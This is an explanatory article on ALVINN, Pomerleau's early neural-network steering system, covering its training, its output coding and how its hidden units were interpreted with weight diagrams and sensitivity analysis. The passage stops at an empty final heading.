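# ALVINN's hidden units and the road cues an early self-driving network learned

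## The ALVINN network, its images and its training

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small neural network that steered test vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It took in a coarse camera image of the road ahead and put out a steering direction. Dean Pomerleau developed it as a doctoral student in computer science, and his thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), is the fullest account of the system. ALVINN is an early learned controller, a system that learns from training data how to turn sensor input into actions instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Pomerleau also examined what his trained networks had learned. The thesis claims that neural networks "are not just black boxes", and its evidence includes hidden units that respond to road shapes, road edges and lane lines, as well as a highway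 network that depended on the grass beside the road and steered badly where a guardrail replaced the grass.

Pomerleau's main test vehicle was the Navlab, a modified Chevy van with colour cameras, a scanning laser rangefinder and onboard computers. A computer could steer it, or a person could drive it like any other van. ALVINN's task was road following, which meant keeping the van on the road and, where there were lanes, in the correct one. Other software chose the route at junctions and controlled the motors that turned the steering wheel.

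Roads differ a great deal, which made driving hard for hand-written vision programs. A program for a lined highway looks for painted lines, which a dirt track doesn't have. For each new kind of road, a programmer had to decide which image features mattered, write detectors for them, and write a rule that turned their positions into a steering direction. Pomerleau instead trained a network to imitate a human driver. While a person drives, a camera records the road and a computer records the steering, and the network learns to produce the steering from the image. Pomerleau's *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* reports that networks trained this way, one for each kind of road, drove on dirt access roads, bicycle paths, suburban streets and lined highways, at speeds up to 55 miles per hour and for distances up to 22 miles without intervention. Because nobody tells the network which image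 features to use, people have to examine it to find out which ones it uses.

### Units, weights and back-propagation

A neural network of this kind consists of units, each holding one number (its activation), and connections between them, each carrying a weight. ALVINN has three layers. The input layer, which Pomerleau called the retina, is a grid of 30 by 32 units that each hold the brightness of one patch of the processed camera image. The output layer is a row of units that stand for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Between the two sit a few hidden units, and each of them does one small calculation:

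h = tanh(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉₆₀x₉₆₀)

The x's are the brightness values on the retina, the w's are the hidden unit's weights, and b is a constant, the bias. The tanh function maps the sum to a value between -1 and 1. A bright patch raises the unit's activation through a positive (excitatory) weight and lowers it through a negative (inhibitory) one. The output units then apply the same calculation to the hidden units' activations. A hidden unit at -1 still affects the output, because through a negative weight it raises an output unit as much as a unit at +1 does through a positive weight of the same size.

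The weights start out random, and a procedure called back-propagation adjusts them. The program runs an image forward through the network, compares the outputs with the right answer, and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error. Then it changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. The size of the change depends on a learning rate, which Pomerleau set at 0.01, and on a momentum of 0.8, which carries part of each change into the next. After enough repetitions, the outputs come close to the driver's steering. The procedure will strengthen the network's response to any pattern of pixels that goes with the right steering in the training images, whether or not the pattern belongs to the road.

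### The size of the network

Pomerleau made the network smaller as he gained experience with it. The first version, described in *ALVINN*, had 1,217 inputs: 960 units for the camera image, 256 for an 8 by 32 image from the laser rangefinder, and one that indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These fed 29 hidden units and 46 outputs, of which 45 coded steering and one supplied the light-or-dark value for the next image. When Pomerleau replaced the rangefinder image with a constant one that showed no obstacles, the driving did not get noticeably worse. By 1990, according to his *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, each network took one sensor image and had five hidden units and no brightness unit. In the thesis, the number of hidden units falls to four, though the Robotics Institute's project page,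 *Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network*, still describes the version with five.

| | First network | 1990 network | Thesis network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input units | 1,217 | 960 | 960 |
| Hidden units | 29 | 5 | 4 |
| Output units | 46 | 30 | 30 |
| Weights, with biases | 36,702 | 4,985 | 3,994 |

Alex Waibel's lecture slides, *ALVINN*, give the last total as 961 × 4 + 5 × 30. The extra input and the extra hidden unit are constants that supply the biases. Counting the same way gives the other two totals.

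Pomerleau chose four hidden units by trial. He tried networks with up to two hidden layers and up to 70 hidden units, and none did significantly better than the four-unit network. Networks with more than four hidden units took longer to train and tended to develop duplicate units that responded to the same images and affected the outputs in the same way. Networks with fewer were less accurate, especially on highways, where the useful features are thin painted lines. On a single-lane road, even a network with no hidden layer steered reasonably well, because the road is one large bright region.

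The network is small enough to inspect completely. Everything it uses from the image passes through four hidden units, each of which outputs a single number. Four pictures of 960 incoming weights each, plus four strips of 30 outgoing weights, show the whole controller apart from its 34 biases. Because there is only one hidden layer, each incoming weight corresponds to a fixed patch of the image, so an observer can arrange a unit's weights in the shape of the retina and compare them directly with a picture of a road.

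### The hill of activation

Thirty output units could code a steering direction by having the unit for the correct direction on and the rest off. With this code, a road that moves a few pixels to the right switches one output fully off and its neighbour fully on, so the network has to learn to change its output sharply in response to a tiny change in its input. The opposite extreme is a single output unit whose activation is the steering angle. That mapping is smooth, but a hidden unit can then only push the steering angle left or right.

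Pomerleau used a compromise, a "hill" of activation centred on the correct direction. Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, gives the target for output unit i as

xᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/10)

where dᵢ is the distance, counted in output units, from unit i to the correct direction. If the correct direction falls halfway between two units, those two get a target of 0.98 and the units further out on each side get 0.80, 0.54, 0.29 and 0.13. The hill can sit anywhere along the row, so the network can express directions that lie between its units. The method of reading the answer back changed over time. The first network took the most active unit, the 1990 network took the centre of mass of the hill around that unit, and the thesis fits a hill of the standard width to the outputs and takes the position of its peak.

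To compare the three codes, Pomerleau trained four networks with each code on 100 images of a single-lane road and tested them on 66 images from another stretch of it. Average steering error, measured as a difference in the curvature of the van's path, was 0.00297 per metre for the hill, 0.00399 for the one-unit-on code and 0.00474 for the single output unit. The code also affected what the hidden units learned. With a single output unit, all four hidden units became copies or inversions of one general left-or-right detector. A hidden unit trained with the hill can support a narrow range of directions, or two separate ranges at once, and its outgoing weights vary smoothly from one output unit to the next, which makes them much easier to read.

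### The image on the retina

The brightness values on the retina are some distance from what a person would see in a black-and-white photograph. A colour camera delivers a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, R, G and B, each between 0 and 255, and the preprocessing combines them as

p = B/255 + B/(R+G+B)

The second term is the share of blue in the pixel's colour. Pavement has a fairly strong blue component, while grass, dirt and yellow paint are strong in red or green and weak in blue. Shadows darken all three colours roughly together, but the share of blue still rises, because the light there comes from the blue sky and the cameras were more sensitive to blue in dim conditions. Shadows therefore come out too bright in the second term and too dark in the first, which is the plain blue value, and the two errors nearly cancel. The plain blue value also helps on roads such as hard-packed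 dirt between soft dirt, where the road and its surroundings match in colour and differ only in brightness.

Some invented but plausible pixel values show the effect:

| Pixel | R, G, B | Average brightness | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement in sun | 120, 120, 120 | 120 | 0.80 |
| Pavement in shadow | 40, 45, 60 | 48 | 0.65 |
| Grass | 60, 100, 40 | 67 | 0.36 |
| Yellow line | 200, 180, 40 | 140 | 0.25 |

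The yellow line is the brightest of the four to the eye but the darkest on the retina, where grass is the second darkest and the shadow on the pavement has mostly disappeared.

The program also shrinks the image from 480 by 512 pixels to 30 by 32. Each retina unit covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and the program averages a random sample of about 3% of those pixels, or roughly eight. Finally, it rescales the small image so that the darkest 5% of its pixels get the value -1, the brightest 5% get +1, and the rest fall in between in proportion to their brightness. Pavement therefore usually appears bright, and grass and yellow lines dark. Each value depends on the rest of the image, so the same patch of ground can get a different value when its surroundings change.

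Pomerleau wanted to do as little preprocessing as possible and let the network find its own features, so he tested whether a network would learn something like the colour formula by itself. He gave it the raw red, green and blue images and an extra layer with three adjustable weights, one per colour. It learned a positive weight for blue and negative weights for red and green, close to the formula. Training took six times as long, so he kept the formula.

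### Simulated roads

The first networks trained only on artificial road images, because Pomerleau doubted at that stage that real driving could supply enough variety. He wrote a program that drew the images from nearly 200 parameters. Pomerleau's technical report *ALVINN* (1989) lists among them the width and curvature of the road, the brightness of the road and of the ground on either side, shadows, and obstacles. The program set the road's position in each image, which determined the correct steering direction. After 40 passes through 1,200 such images, the network came within two output units of the correct answer on about 90% of new artificial images. It then steered the Navlab along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

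The artificial images took about six hours to generate, and training on them took another 45 minutes on a supercomputer. Mismatches between the artificial images and real roads were a bigger problem. A network trained on artificial roads that curved less than the test road failed on a sharp bend. A generator for multi-lane or off-road scenes would have been prohibitively complex. Road brightness rarely changes from one image to the next, so the first network could have learned the shortcut of copying its light-or-dark input straight to the matching output. To prevent that, Pomerleau gave the input random values early in training.

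### Training on-the-fly

Pomerleau replaced simulation with training on-the-fly, in which the network learns from live camera images while a person drives, with the person's current steering as the target. On its own, this method has two faults. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network gets no examples of how to return from the edge. A long straight stretch at the end of a session can also overwrite what the network had learned about bends. Pomerleau considered asking the driver to swerve on purpose, but someone would have had to switch learning off for each swerve outward, and swerving in traffic is dangerous.

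Instead he simulated different van positions in software. The program makes 14 more images from each camera image, showing the scene as it would look with the van shifted by up to 0.6 metres to either side and turned by up to 6 degrees. (The 1990 paper describes shifts of up to 1.25 metres, and *Efficient Training* describes a version with sideways shifts only.) The geometry is simple if the ground is flat. The program projects each pixel of the new image onto the ground, finds where that point lies in the original image, and copies the value.

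Some points in a shifted image lie outside the original image, and the program has to fill them in. At first it copied the nearest visible point, which smeared lane lines sideways at the border. The length of the smear and the correct steering direction both depended on how far the program had shifted the image, so the network learned to steer by the smear. It drove poorly because live images contain no smears. The smear was a proxy feature, one that predicts the right action in training but can change or vanish while the right action stays the same. Pomerleau then filled the gaps along lines parallel to the van's heading, as real road edges and lane lines run, and average error on 100 test images fell from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

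Each shifted image also needs a new steering target. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was heading for a point in the road a fixed distance l ahead, about as far as the van travels in two to three seconds, and computed the arc that would reach the same point from the new position. With the driver on an arc of radius r_p, a sideways shift s and a rotation θ, the new radius r follows in three steps:

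d_p = r_p − √(r_p² − l²)

d = cos θ · (d_p + s + l tan θ)

r = (l² + d²) / 2d

Here d_p is the distance between the target point and where the van would end up if it drove straight ahead for the distance l from its original position, and d is the same distance if the van started from its new position. If the driver is going straight (d_p = 0), the lookahead l is 10 metres and the van is shifted half a metre without rotation, then d is 0.5 metres and the van should steer back along an arc with a radius of about 100 metres. If the required turn is sharper than the outputs can represent, the program discards the shift and draws another.

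The 15 images then replace 15 older ones in a buffer of 200 training patterns. Discarding the oldest patterns let those from one long bend fill the buffer. Discarding those with the lowest error kept the driver's own mistakes, since the network never learned to match them. Pomerleau instead discarded whichever patterns would bring the buffer's average steering direction closest to straight ahead, reasoning that left and right turns even out in the long run. This balances the steering directions but not the scenery. After each exchange, the program makes one back-propagation pass through all 200 patterns. A cycle took about 2.5 seconds and a network needed about 100 of them, so it learned to drive from roughly a hundred live images in about four minutes.

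Pomerleau tested the two additions, shifted images and a buffer, on a paved bicycle path. He trained three networks on a 150-metre stretch that ended in a long right turn, gave each the same number of images, and let each drive a separate 100-metre stretch at 4 miles per hour. The network trained with neither addition soon ran off the right side of the path. With shifted images alone, the van stayed on the path but averaged 28.9 centimetres right of centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7. With both additions, the average offset was 2.7 centimetres and the standard deviation 14.8. The test used only one network per scheme and one path, but the differences are large, and the first two networks erred towards the right, as expected after training that ended in a right turn. On a later day, with fewer fallen leaves on the path, a network trained with both additions drove with a standard deviation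 of 7.2 centimetres, compared with 5.5 for a human driver.

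## Drawing and reading a hidden unit's weights

A trained ALVINN network stores everything it has learned in its weights, and Pomerleau began his analysis by drawing them. Each weight diagram shows one hidden unit, with its weights from the retina in one panel and its weights to the steering units in another. Before training, both panels look like noise, which Waibel compares to salt and pepper in his lecture slides. During training, patches of similar weights form, and an observer can try to work out which road feature each patch responds to.

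### From weights to a picture

The observer lays out the 960 incoming weights in 30 rows and 32 columns, so that each weight sits where its pixel sits in the image. Light squares stand for excitatory weights and dark squares for inhibitory ones. This picture shows the unit's receptive field. The outgoing weights form a strip of 30 squares, ordered by steering direction from sharp left to sharp right, which shows the unit's projective field. Pomerleau took the term "projective field" from the neuroscientists Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski, who had looked at where a unit's connections lead as well as where they come from.

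The receptive field diagram has the same pattern of light and dark as the image that excites the unit most. Every pixel lies between -1 and 1, so the unit's weighted sum is largest when each pixel with a positive weight is fully bright and each pixel with a negative weight is fully dark. Where a weight is close to zero, the pixel's brightness makes almost no difference. No real scene will match the pattern exactly, so the observer has to propose a feature of real images that roughly matches it, such as a bright road on the left.

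We can check the proposed reading against the projective field. If the road appears on the left of the image, the van should steer left, so a unit that responds to such a road should have positive weights to the left-turn outputs. This check is weak when the reading predicts only "left" or "right", because a mistaken reading would pass about half the time. It is much stronger when the reading predicts several groups of positive weights at particular places along the strip.

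The observer also has to read the two panels together, because light and dark have no meaning on their own. Since the tanh function is symmetric around zero, reversing the sign of a hidden unit's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights would change the sign of its activation on every image, but the reversed outgoing weights would cancel that change and the van would steer exactly as before. A dark road shape on the left with negative weights to the left-turn outputs therefore has the same effect as a light one with positive weights to those outputs.

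### Spatial order and the early weight displays

Pomerleau considered weight diagrams more useful for driving than for most other tasks because position matters so much in driving. Neighbouring retina units cover neighbouring patches of ground, and neighbouring output units represent similar turns. The camera is fixed to the van, so on flat ground a road half a metre to the left always falls on about the same pixels. A network that recognises letters often has to give the same answer wherever the letter lies. Only the strokes' relative positions matter, which makes the weight for a single pixel much harder to interpret.

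The network has no built-in information about this layout. Every retina unit connects to every hidden unit, and nothing in the connections marks two pixels as neighbours. In the first ALVINN paper, Pomerleau listed local connections as a possible way to build in such information. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, the network could learn to steer just as well, but its weight diagrams would look like noise until someone undid the scrambling. Inputs with no natural layout, such as a list of a patient's test results, have no arrangement that would turn the weights into a recognisable shape.

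Several groups were already drawing weights in the 1980s. Pomerleau cites work by Garrison Cottrell on face recognition, Yann LeCun's group on handwritten characters, and Waibel's group on speech. Waibel and Hampshire's *Building Blocks for Speech*, published in the August 1989 issue of the computer magazine BYTE, examines a network that distinguishes the consonants b, d and g. Its input is also a grid, with time along one side and frequency along the other. Each unit in the first hidden layer receives three 10-millisecond slices with 16 frequency values each, so it has 48 incoming weights to draw.

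The display for one of these units showed positive weights in the middle frequencies that sloped downwards over time, and others that sloped upwards. Waibel and Hampshire read the unit as a detector of falling and rising formants, the bands of strong frequencies that characterise vowels. They checked this reading against a recording of the syllable "do", in which the activity between 800 and 1,600 hertz slopes downwards after the vowel begins, and found that the unit responded strongly there. The reading also agreed with experiments showing that human listeners rely heavily on these changes in the formants.

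Speech has the same position problem as letters, since a consonant can come at any moment. The speech network handles this by sliding the same 48 weights along the recording, so that a sloping pattern means the same thing at any time. This helps only with the first hidden layer, because the second layer receives its input from eight hidden units whose order is arbitrary, and the weights on those inputs don't form a picture along that side of the grid. ALVINN avoids the difficulty because it has a single hidden layer between an ordered image and an ordered row of steering directions.

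Touretzky and Pomerleau (1989) discussed interpretation in *What's hidden in the hidden units?*, published in the same issue of *Byte*. David Touretzky was Pomerleau's thesis adviser. The issue's contents page (Byte, 1989), which prints "Layers" instead of "units" in the title, describes hidden layers as easy to interpret for a geometrical problem but otherwise not yet fully understood. The two later published a conference paper devoted to ALVINN, *Analysis of Feature Detectors Learned by a Neural Network Autonomous Driving System* (Pomerleau and Touretzky, 1993).

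### Filters for whole roads

When all the training roads had the same width, most hidden units became filters for whole roads. Pomerleau found that each of these units typically responded to one to three road positions.

His simplest example comes from a network trained on a single-lane road. The receptive field has a light trapezoid on the left, the shape of a straight road in perspective. The projective field has positive weights to the outputs for a sharp left turn and strongly negative weights to those for a slight left and a sharp right. Both fields are consistent with the unit detecting a road on the left, which calls for a sharp left turn to bring the van back to the middle.

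Some of the weights in the middle of the trapezoid are negative, although a plain template for a bright road would have positive weights there. Pomerleau concluded that the unit combined two standard image-processing techniques, finding a region and finding its edges, and that it gave the most weight to the trapezoid's border.

A toy row of eight pixels shows why the road's border is more useful than its middle. If road pixels are +1 and grass pixels are -1, a unit with the weights (-1, 1, 1, 1, -1, 0, 0, 0) is a filter for a road on pixels 2 to 4. For that road, the products add up to 5. If the road moves one pixel to the right, the sum falls to 1. The whole drop comes from pixel 2, which changes from road to grass, and pixel 5, which changes from grass to road. Pixel 3 is road in both cases, so it adds the same amount to both sums. If its weight were 0, the sums would be 4 and 0, and if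 it were -1, they would be 3 and -1. The difference is always 4, so the weight in the middle of the road hardly matters for telling the two positions apart.

The left-road unit also has some positive weights on the right side of the retina and three slightly positive weights to the outputs for a slight right turn. A road just right of centre excites the unit a little, and it then weakly favours a slight right turn. The description "road on the left" covers the unit's main effect but omits this one.

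A second unit clearly responds to two road positions. Its receptive field contains two overlapping road shapes, one slightly left of centre and one slightly right, and its projective field has two groups of positive weights, one for a slight left turn and one for a slight right turn. The two roads match the two turns, which is a fairly demanding check between the panels because both pairs have to agree.

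Such a unit cannot determine by itself which of the two turns to make, so the network has to combine it with other hidden units, as Waibel's slides note. The table gives an invented example with five steering directions and two hidden units, one that responds to roads on either side of centre and one that only distinguishes left from right.

| | Sharp left | Slight left | Straight | Slight right | Sharp right |
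|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weights of the two-road unit | 0 | 1 | -1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outgoing weights of the left-or-right unit | 1 | 1 | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| Sum for a road slightly left (activations 1 and 1) | 1 | 2 | -1 | 0 | -1 |
| Sum for a road slightly right (1 and -1) | -1 | 0 | -1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum for a centred road (-1 and 0) | 0 | -1 | 1 | -1 | 0 |

In each case the correct direction has the largest sum. Two units are enough for three directions, partly because a negative activation also carries information. Units that cover several road positions are harder to describe than single-road filters, but they help explain how a network can work with four hidden units.

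### Edge detectors for roads of varying width

Training on roads of widely varying width produced different hidden units. In the typical example that Pomerleau published, the receptive field has one abrupt change from light to dark along a diagonal line on the left. The weights on the road side of this line are negative, so the unit responds to the left edge of a road that is darker than its surroundings.

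The projective field has positive weights to a wide range of steering directions. This fits the reading, because the left edge alone does not determine where the middle of the road is. The wider the road, the further right its middle lies from that edge, and the further right the van has to steer. To locate the middle, the network also needs other hidden units that detect the right edge.

The row of eight pixels shows the advantage of edge filters. The next table compares three of them with the earlier whole-road filter, on a narrow road and a wide road that share a left edge.

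| Filter | Weights | Road on pixels 2–4 | Road on pixels 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole road | (-1, 1, 1, 1, -1, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 3 |
| Left edge at pixel 2 | (-1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Right edge at pixel 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1, -1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Right edge at pixel 6 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, -1, 0) | 0 | 2 |

The whole-road filter responds less to the wide road, even though the road's left edge is in the same place. Its sum of 3 is also ambiguous, because a road on pixels 1 to 4 gives the same sum but has its middle one and a half pixels further left. The left-edge filter gives 2 for both roads in the table, and the right-edge filters distinguish between them.

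Varying widths also multiply the number of whole roads that a set of filters would have to cover. A row of 32 pixels, with roads from 5 to 14 pixels wide and at least one pixel of grass on each side, can contain 215 different roads. The left edge of such a road has only 26 possible positions, and so does the right edge. ALVINN's hidden units respond to ranges of positions, so the network doesn't need one unit for each, but having fewer possibilities to cover still favours edge filters when there are only a few units. With a single width, a whole-road filter has no such disadvantage. It also uses evidence from both edges at once, which should make it less sensitive to noise in a few pixels.

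The toy sums show why edge detectors would be useful, but they don't prove that back-propagation must find them. The evidence that it does comes from the two trained networks, and Pomerleau illustrates each with one or two units that he describes as typical. He doesn't count how many units of each kind appeared over repeated training runs. Still, the two networks differ in the expected direction, and Pomerleau presented this difference as a main advantage of the approach in the first ALVINN paper.

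### The rangefinder weights

An observer has more to check in the first ALVINN network, because each hidden unit also had 256 weights from the laser rangefinder, plus one weight to and one from the road-brightness unit. High values in the rangefinder image mean nearby objects. Pomerleau drew all these weights for a two-road unit and a left-edge unit.

The two-road unit's weights from the camera and its weights to and from the brightness units all fit a road lighter than its surroundings. The rangefinder panel shows that obstacles at the sides of the scene raise the unit's activation, while obstacles in the middle, where the two roads lie, lower it. Similarly, the left-edge unit's activation rises with obstacles beyond the road's boundary and falls with obstacles within it. The camera and the rangefinder are separate sensors with different fields of view, so their agreement makes these readings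 more convincing than a match between two panels alone.

The rangefinder weights are relatively small, however. Pomerleau explained that the range image shows where obstacles are but nothing explicit about the road. The network had also driven about as well as usual in the test drive with a constant range image. A constant image adds the same amount to a hidden unit's sum every time, much as a bias does, so the network was steering without any live range information. An observer can therefore find a sensible pattern in weights that the driving doesn't depend on.

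Pomerleau gives no measurements for this test, which involved following a road with no obstacles to avoid. He expected the rangefinder to matter much more off the road, where avoiding obstacles is a larger part of the task.

### How the output code shapes the hidden units

The diagrams depend on the output code as well as the roads. When Pomerleau compared the three codes on the same training images, the hidden units looked different.

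Networks trained to turn one output unit on and the rest off had receptive fields with narrow, sharply bounded stripes. The outgoing weights often jumped from one output unit to the next, especially in two of the four hidden units. This code treats neighbouring directions as unrelated classes, so each output unit needs its own training examples. With 100 images spread over 30 directions, each unit has about three. These networks took about 160 passes through the training images to perform best, compared with 80 for the other two codes.

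Using a single output unit had the opposite result. Four hidden units developed broad, very smooth receptive fields that were copies or inversions of one another.

The back-propagation formula suggests why the units collapse into copies. The procedure changes a hidden unit's incoming weights in proportion to an error signal, which for hidden unit j is

δⱼ = (1 − hⱼ²) · (vⱼ₁δ₁ + vⱼ₂δ₂ + … + vⱼ₃₀δ₃₀)

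where hⱼ is the unit's activation, vⱼₖ is its weight to output unit k, and δₖ is the error signal at that output. With 30 outputs, each hidden unit receives its own mixture of 30 errors and can develop in its own direction. With one output, the bracket shrinks to a single product, vⱼδ. Every hidden unit then receives the same error on a given image, apart from a scale factor and a sign, and there is little to push the units apart. The four of them end up doing the work of one.

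With the hill, the hidden units stayed distinct. In one of them, a positive activation supports directions from straight ahead to a moderately sharp left. A negative activation supports either a sharp left or a moderately sharp right, because two short groups of the unit's outgoing weights are negative. With a single output, if some features of an image supported a sharp left and others a sharp right, their effects would cancel and the van would drive straight.

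The output code alone can change a receptive field from narrow stripes to a broad gradient, so anyone attributing a difference between two diagrams to the roads should compare networks with the same code.

### Weights without a clear reading

Pomerleau could not explain some of the weights. In the left-edge unit, the column of pixels at the far right of the retina has large weights, even though it is far from the edge that the unit otherwise detects. He called these weights puzzling and took them as a sign that interpreting diagrams by eye gives only a rough account of what a unit does.

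The diagram doesn't show how much these weights matter. A large weight has little effect on the steering if its pixel hardly changes from image to image, or if another large weight with the opposite sign cancels its effect. Many small weights can also add up to a large effect when their pixels change together, as they do when a road moves across the image. Replacing the far-right column with a constant brightness, much as he had replaced the rangefinder image, would have been one way to test whether the driving depended on it.

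Other units are hard to read as a whole. Pomerleau shows one from a network trained on single-lane roads and describes it as more typical than the clear examples, so the diagrams with an obvious reading are probably not a fair sample of the networks' hidden units. The unit has positive weights on the left of the retina and to the left-turn outputs, so it presumably responds to a road on the left and favours a left turn. Its effect on the steering when the road is in the middle or on the right is much less clear from the drawing, which also doesn't show what the other three hidden units are doing on the same image. Pomerleau therefore developed sensitivity analysis, in which he measured a hidden unit's contribution while he varied the road's position and orientation.

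## Checking a reading by moving the road through the image

If a hidden unit's weight diagram shows light squares on the left of the retina, a reader can predict that a road on the left will excite the unit. But the unit's activation depends on a sum of 960 products of weight and brightness, which nobody can work out by eye. Testing the prediction requires putting a road on the left of the image and recording the activation.

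Researchers working on other tasks also found weight diagrams hard to use. Shultz and Elman wrote in a 1993 conference paper that the diagrams occasionally yield insights, but that their most notable features are often how complex the weights are and how much they vary between networks that learned the same problem. A reading of one trained network may therefore not hold for another, even if both steer equally well.

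### Activation times weight

For his sensitivity analysis, Pomerleau recorded the hidden unit's activation on a set of road images in which the road's position and orientation varied systematically. Anyone repeating the analysis could make such images with an artificial road generator, or by shifting and turning a camera image in software, as in on-the-fly training.

He then looked up one of the hidden unit's 30 outgoing weights, the one to the output unit that represents the correct steering direction for that position and orientation of the road. As the road moves through the image, the correct output unit changes, so he used a different weight.

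Finally, he multiplied the two numbers. For hidden unit j and a road at position s and orientation θ, the contribution is

Cⱼ(s, θ) = hⱼ(s, θ) · vⱼₖ

where hⱼ is the unit's activation, k is the correct output unit for that image, and vⱼₖ is the weight between them. If the activation is -0.8 and the weight is -0.5, the contribution is +0.4. Someone who looked only at the activation might call the unit inactive, and someone who looked only at the weight might think that it opposes the right answer, but on this image it supports it. With a squashing function that runs from 0 to 1, an inactive unit would contribute almost nothing.

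The contributions are exact because the four of them and the bias add up to an output unit's whole input. This sum works because only one layer of weights lies between the hidden units and the steering output. For deeper networks, *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) proposed a measure called conductance, the flow of attribution through a hidden unit.

"Sensitivity analysis" can also mean a statistical technique that measures how a network's inputs affect its output, as it does in *NEURAL NETS TELL WHY*, a 1991 article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's*. Pomerleau's method measures what the hidden units contribute. Pomerleau and Touretzky (1993) discussed the method in *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis*, a paper at the same conference as their paper on ALVINN's feature detectors.

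### The unit with no clear reading

Pomerleau applied the method to the single-lane unit whose diagram he had found hard to interpret. He plotted the activation, the weight and their product, each as a surface over road position and orientation.

The activation surface confirmed the obvious part of the reading. The unit's activation was positive when the road was on the left or headed left, and negative when it was on the right or headed right. The weight surface was also high for roads on the left, but it had a diagonal valley down the middle, where the road was near the centre and headed almost straight. A positive activation there would work against the correct answer.

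The activation in the valley is negative, however, so the product is positive and the valley becomes a ridge. The unit therefore helps the van drive straight as well as turn left. The product surface also has a smaller peak for roads that need an extreme right turn, where both numbers are again negative. The surface falls below zero on only a few images. These invented values follow the same pattern:

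| Road in the image | Activation | Weight to correct output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Centre | -0.8 | -0.5 | 0.40 |
| Slightly right | -0.9 | 0.1 | -0.09 |
| Far right | -1.0 | -0.3 | 0.30 |

The ridge runs diagonally because different combinations of position and orientation require the same steering. In the formula for the steering arc, the displacement d for a driver going straight is s cos θ + l sin θ. With a lookahead l of 10 metres, a van in the centre that has turned by about 2.9 degrees has the same displacement as one that is half a metre off centre but parallel to the road, so both have the same correct output unit and the same weight.

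### Units that suppress wrong answers

Pomerleau then plotted the contributions of all four hidden units in a network trained on a single-lane road. The plots showed how the units worked together, which the network's weight diagrams barely indicated. Where one unit gave the correct output little support, another supported it more strongly. The sum of their contributions was strongly positive for nearly every road position and orientation, though somewhat smaller for sharp left turns.

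All of this support came from units 1 and 3. Units 2 and 4 lowered the correct output for almost every image, which suggested that the network would steer better without them. Pomerleau doubted this, because back-propagation combined with weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights, should have brought the outgoing weights of a purely harmful unit close to zero.

The activation surface of unit 2 showed that the unit responded to a wide range of roads, which revealed little about its role in steering.

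The explanation is that, to steer correctly, the network has to keep the wrong output units low as well as raise the right ones. If the hill of activation is centered halfway between two units near the middle of the row, ten output units have targets of at least 0.13, and the other 20 have targets of 0.04 or less. A negative bias could hold down an output that should always be low, but which 20 should be low depends on the road, so the hidden units have to help hold them down.

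Pomerleau therefore repeated the analysis for the output unit 15 places away from the correct one. In a row of 30, every unit has exactly one such partner. Units 2 and 4 turned out to be crucial for suppressing it, especially on roads that needed a shallow turn, where units 1 and 3 didn't do so. The total input to this wrong output was negative for every position and orientation, and its activation was close to -1. (The hill formula gives a target of almost 0 at that distance, so Pomerleau probably rescaled the targets to run from -1 to 1.)

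An invented example for a single image, with the biases left out, shows how a unit can lower the correct output and still be useful:

| Contribution to | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 1.5 | -0.3 | 1.0 | -0.2 | 2.0 | 0.96 |
| Output 15 places away | 0.5 | -1.7 | 0.4 | -1.4 | -2.2 | -0.98 |

Without units 2 and 4, the correct output would rise slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99, but the wrong output would jump from -0.98 to 0.72, and the network would support two very different directions at once. The two units reduce the correct output only slightly because the tanh function flattens out near 1.

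Shultz and Elman describe a related measure, introduced by Sanger in 1989, that multiplies a unit's activation by its outgoing weight and by the sign of the output's target. A unit that lowers an output with a negative target therefore gets a positive score. By this measure, the suppressing units would have looked useful on the wrong outputs, though still harmful on the correct one.

For each image, Pomerleau plotted only one wrong output, which was far from the correct one. Small steering errors show up in units much closer to the correct one. If the hill's peak is two places off, the correct output can still have a positive activation, so a surface that is positive everywhere rules out large errors but not small ones. Plotting the position of the fitted hill against the correct direction would reveal both.

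### Two networks with known gaps

To test whether the method would expose a bad network, Pomerleau trained two networks on incomplete data. He trained one on a stretch of single-lane road with straight sections and right turns but no left turns, and the other on a stretch with no turns. For both, he left out the shifted and rotated images that would normally have made up for the missing turns.

The weight diagrams had patches of light and dark much like those of other networks, and Pomerleau judged that the fault would be hard to infer from them. He then plotted the activation of the correct output unit. In the network trained without left turns, this output was strongly suppressed wherever the road required a left turn. In the network trained without any turns, the plot showed failures on sharp turns in both directions.

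The result for left turns makes sense given the training images. None of them had a target hill over the sharp-left outputs, so back-propagation could reduce the error by keeping those outputs low on every image.

In these tests, Pomerleau already knew what was missing from the training, and the surfaces showed it in the right place. He did not ask anyone to find an unknown fault. He also tested only two networks, both with severe gaps, so the tests don't show how small a fault the method would catch.

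Anyone who could feed images to the network and read its outputs could draw the surface that exposed the failures, without knowing anything about the hidden units. The surface is useful because the images are chosen systematically. Pomerleau often measured a network by comparing its steering with a driver's on recorded images, but such recordings contain few of the situations in which a network has to recover. A sweep through positions and orientations includes them. Pomerleau suggested using the surfaces to find the situations that need more training examples. The separate contributions of the hidden units can then help trace which units cause a failure.

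### Stimulus tests and cluster analysis

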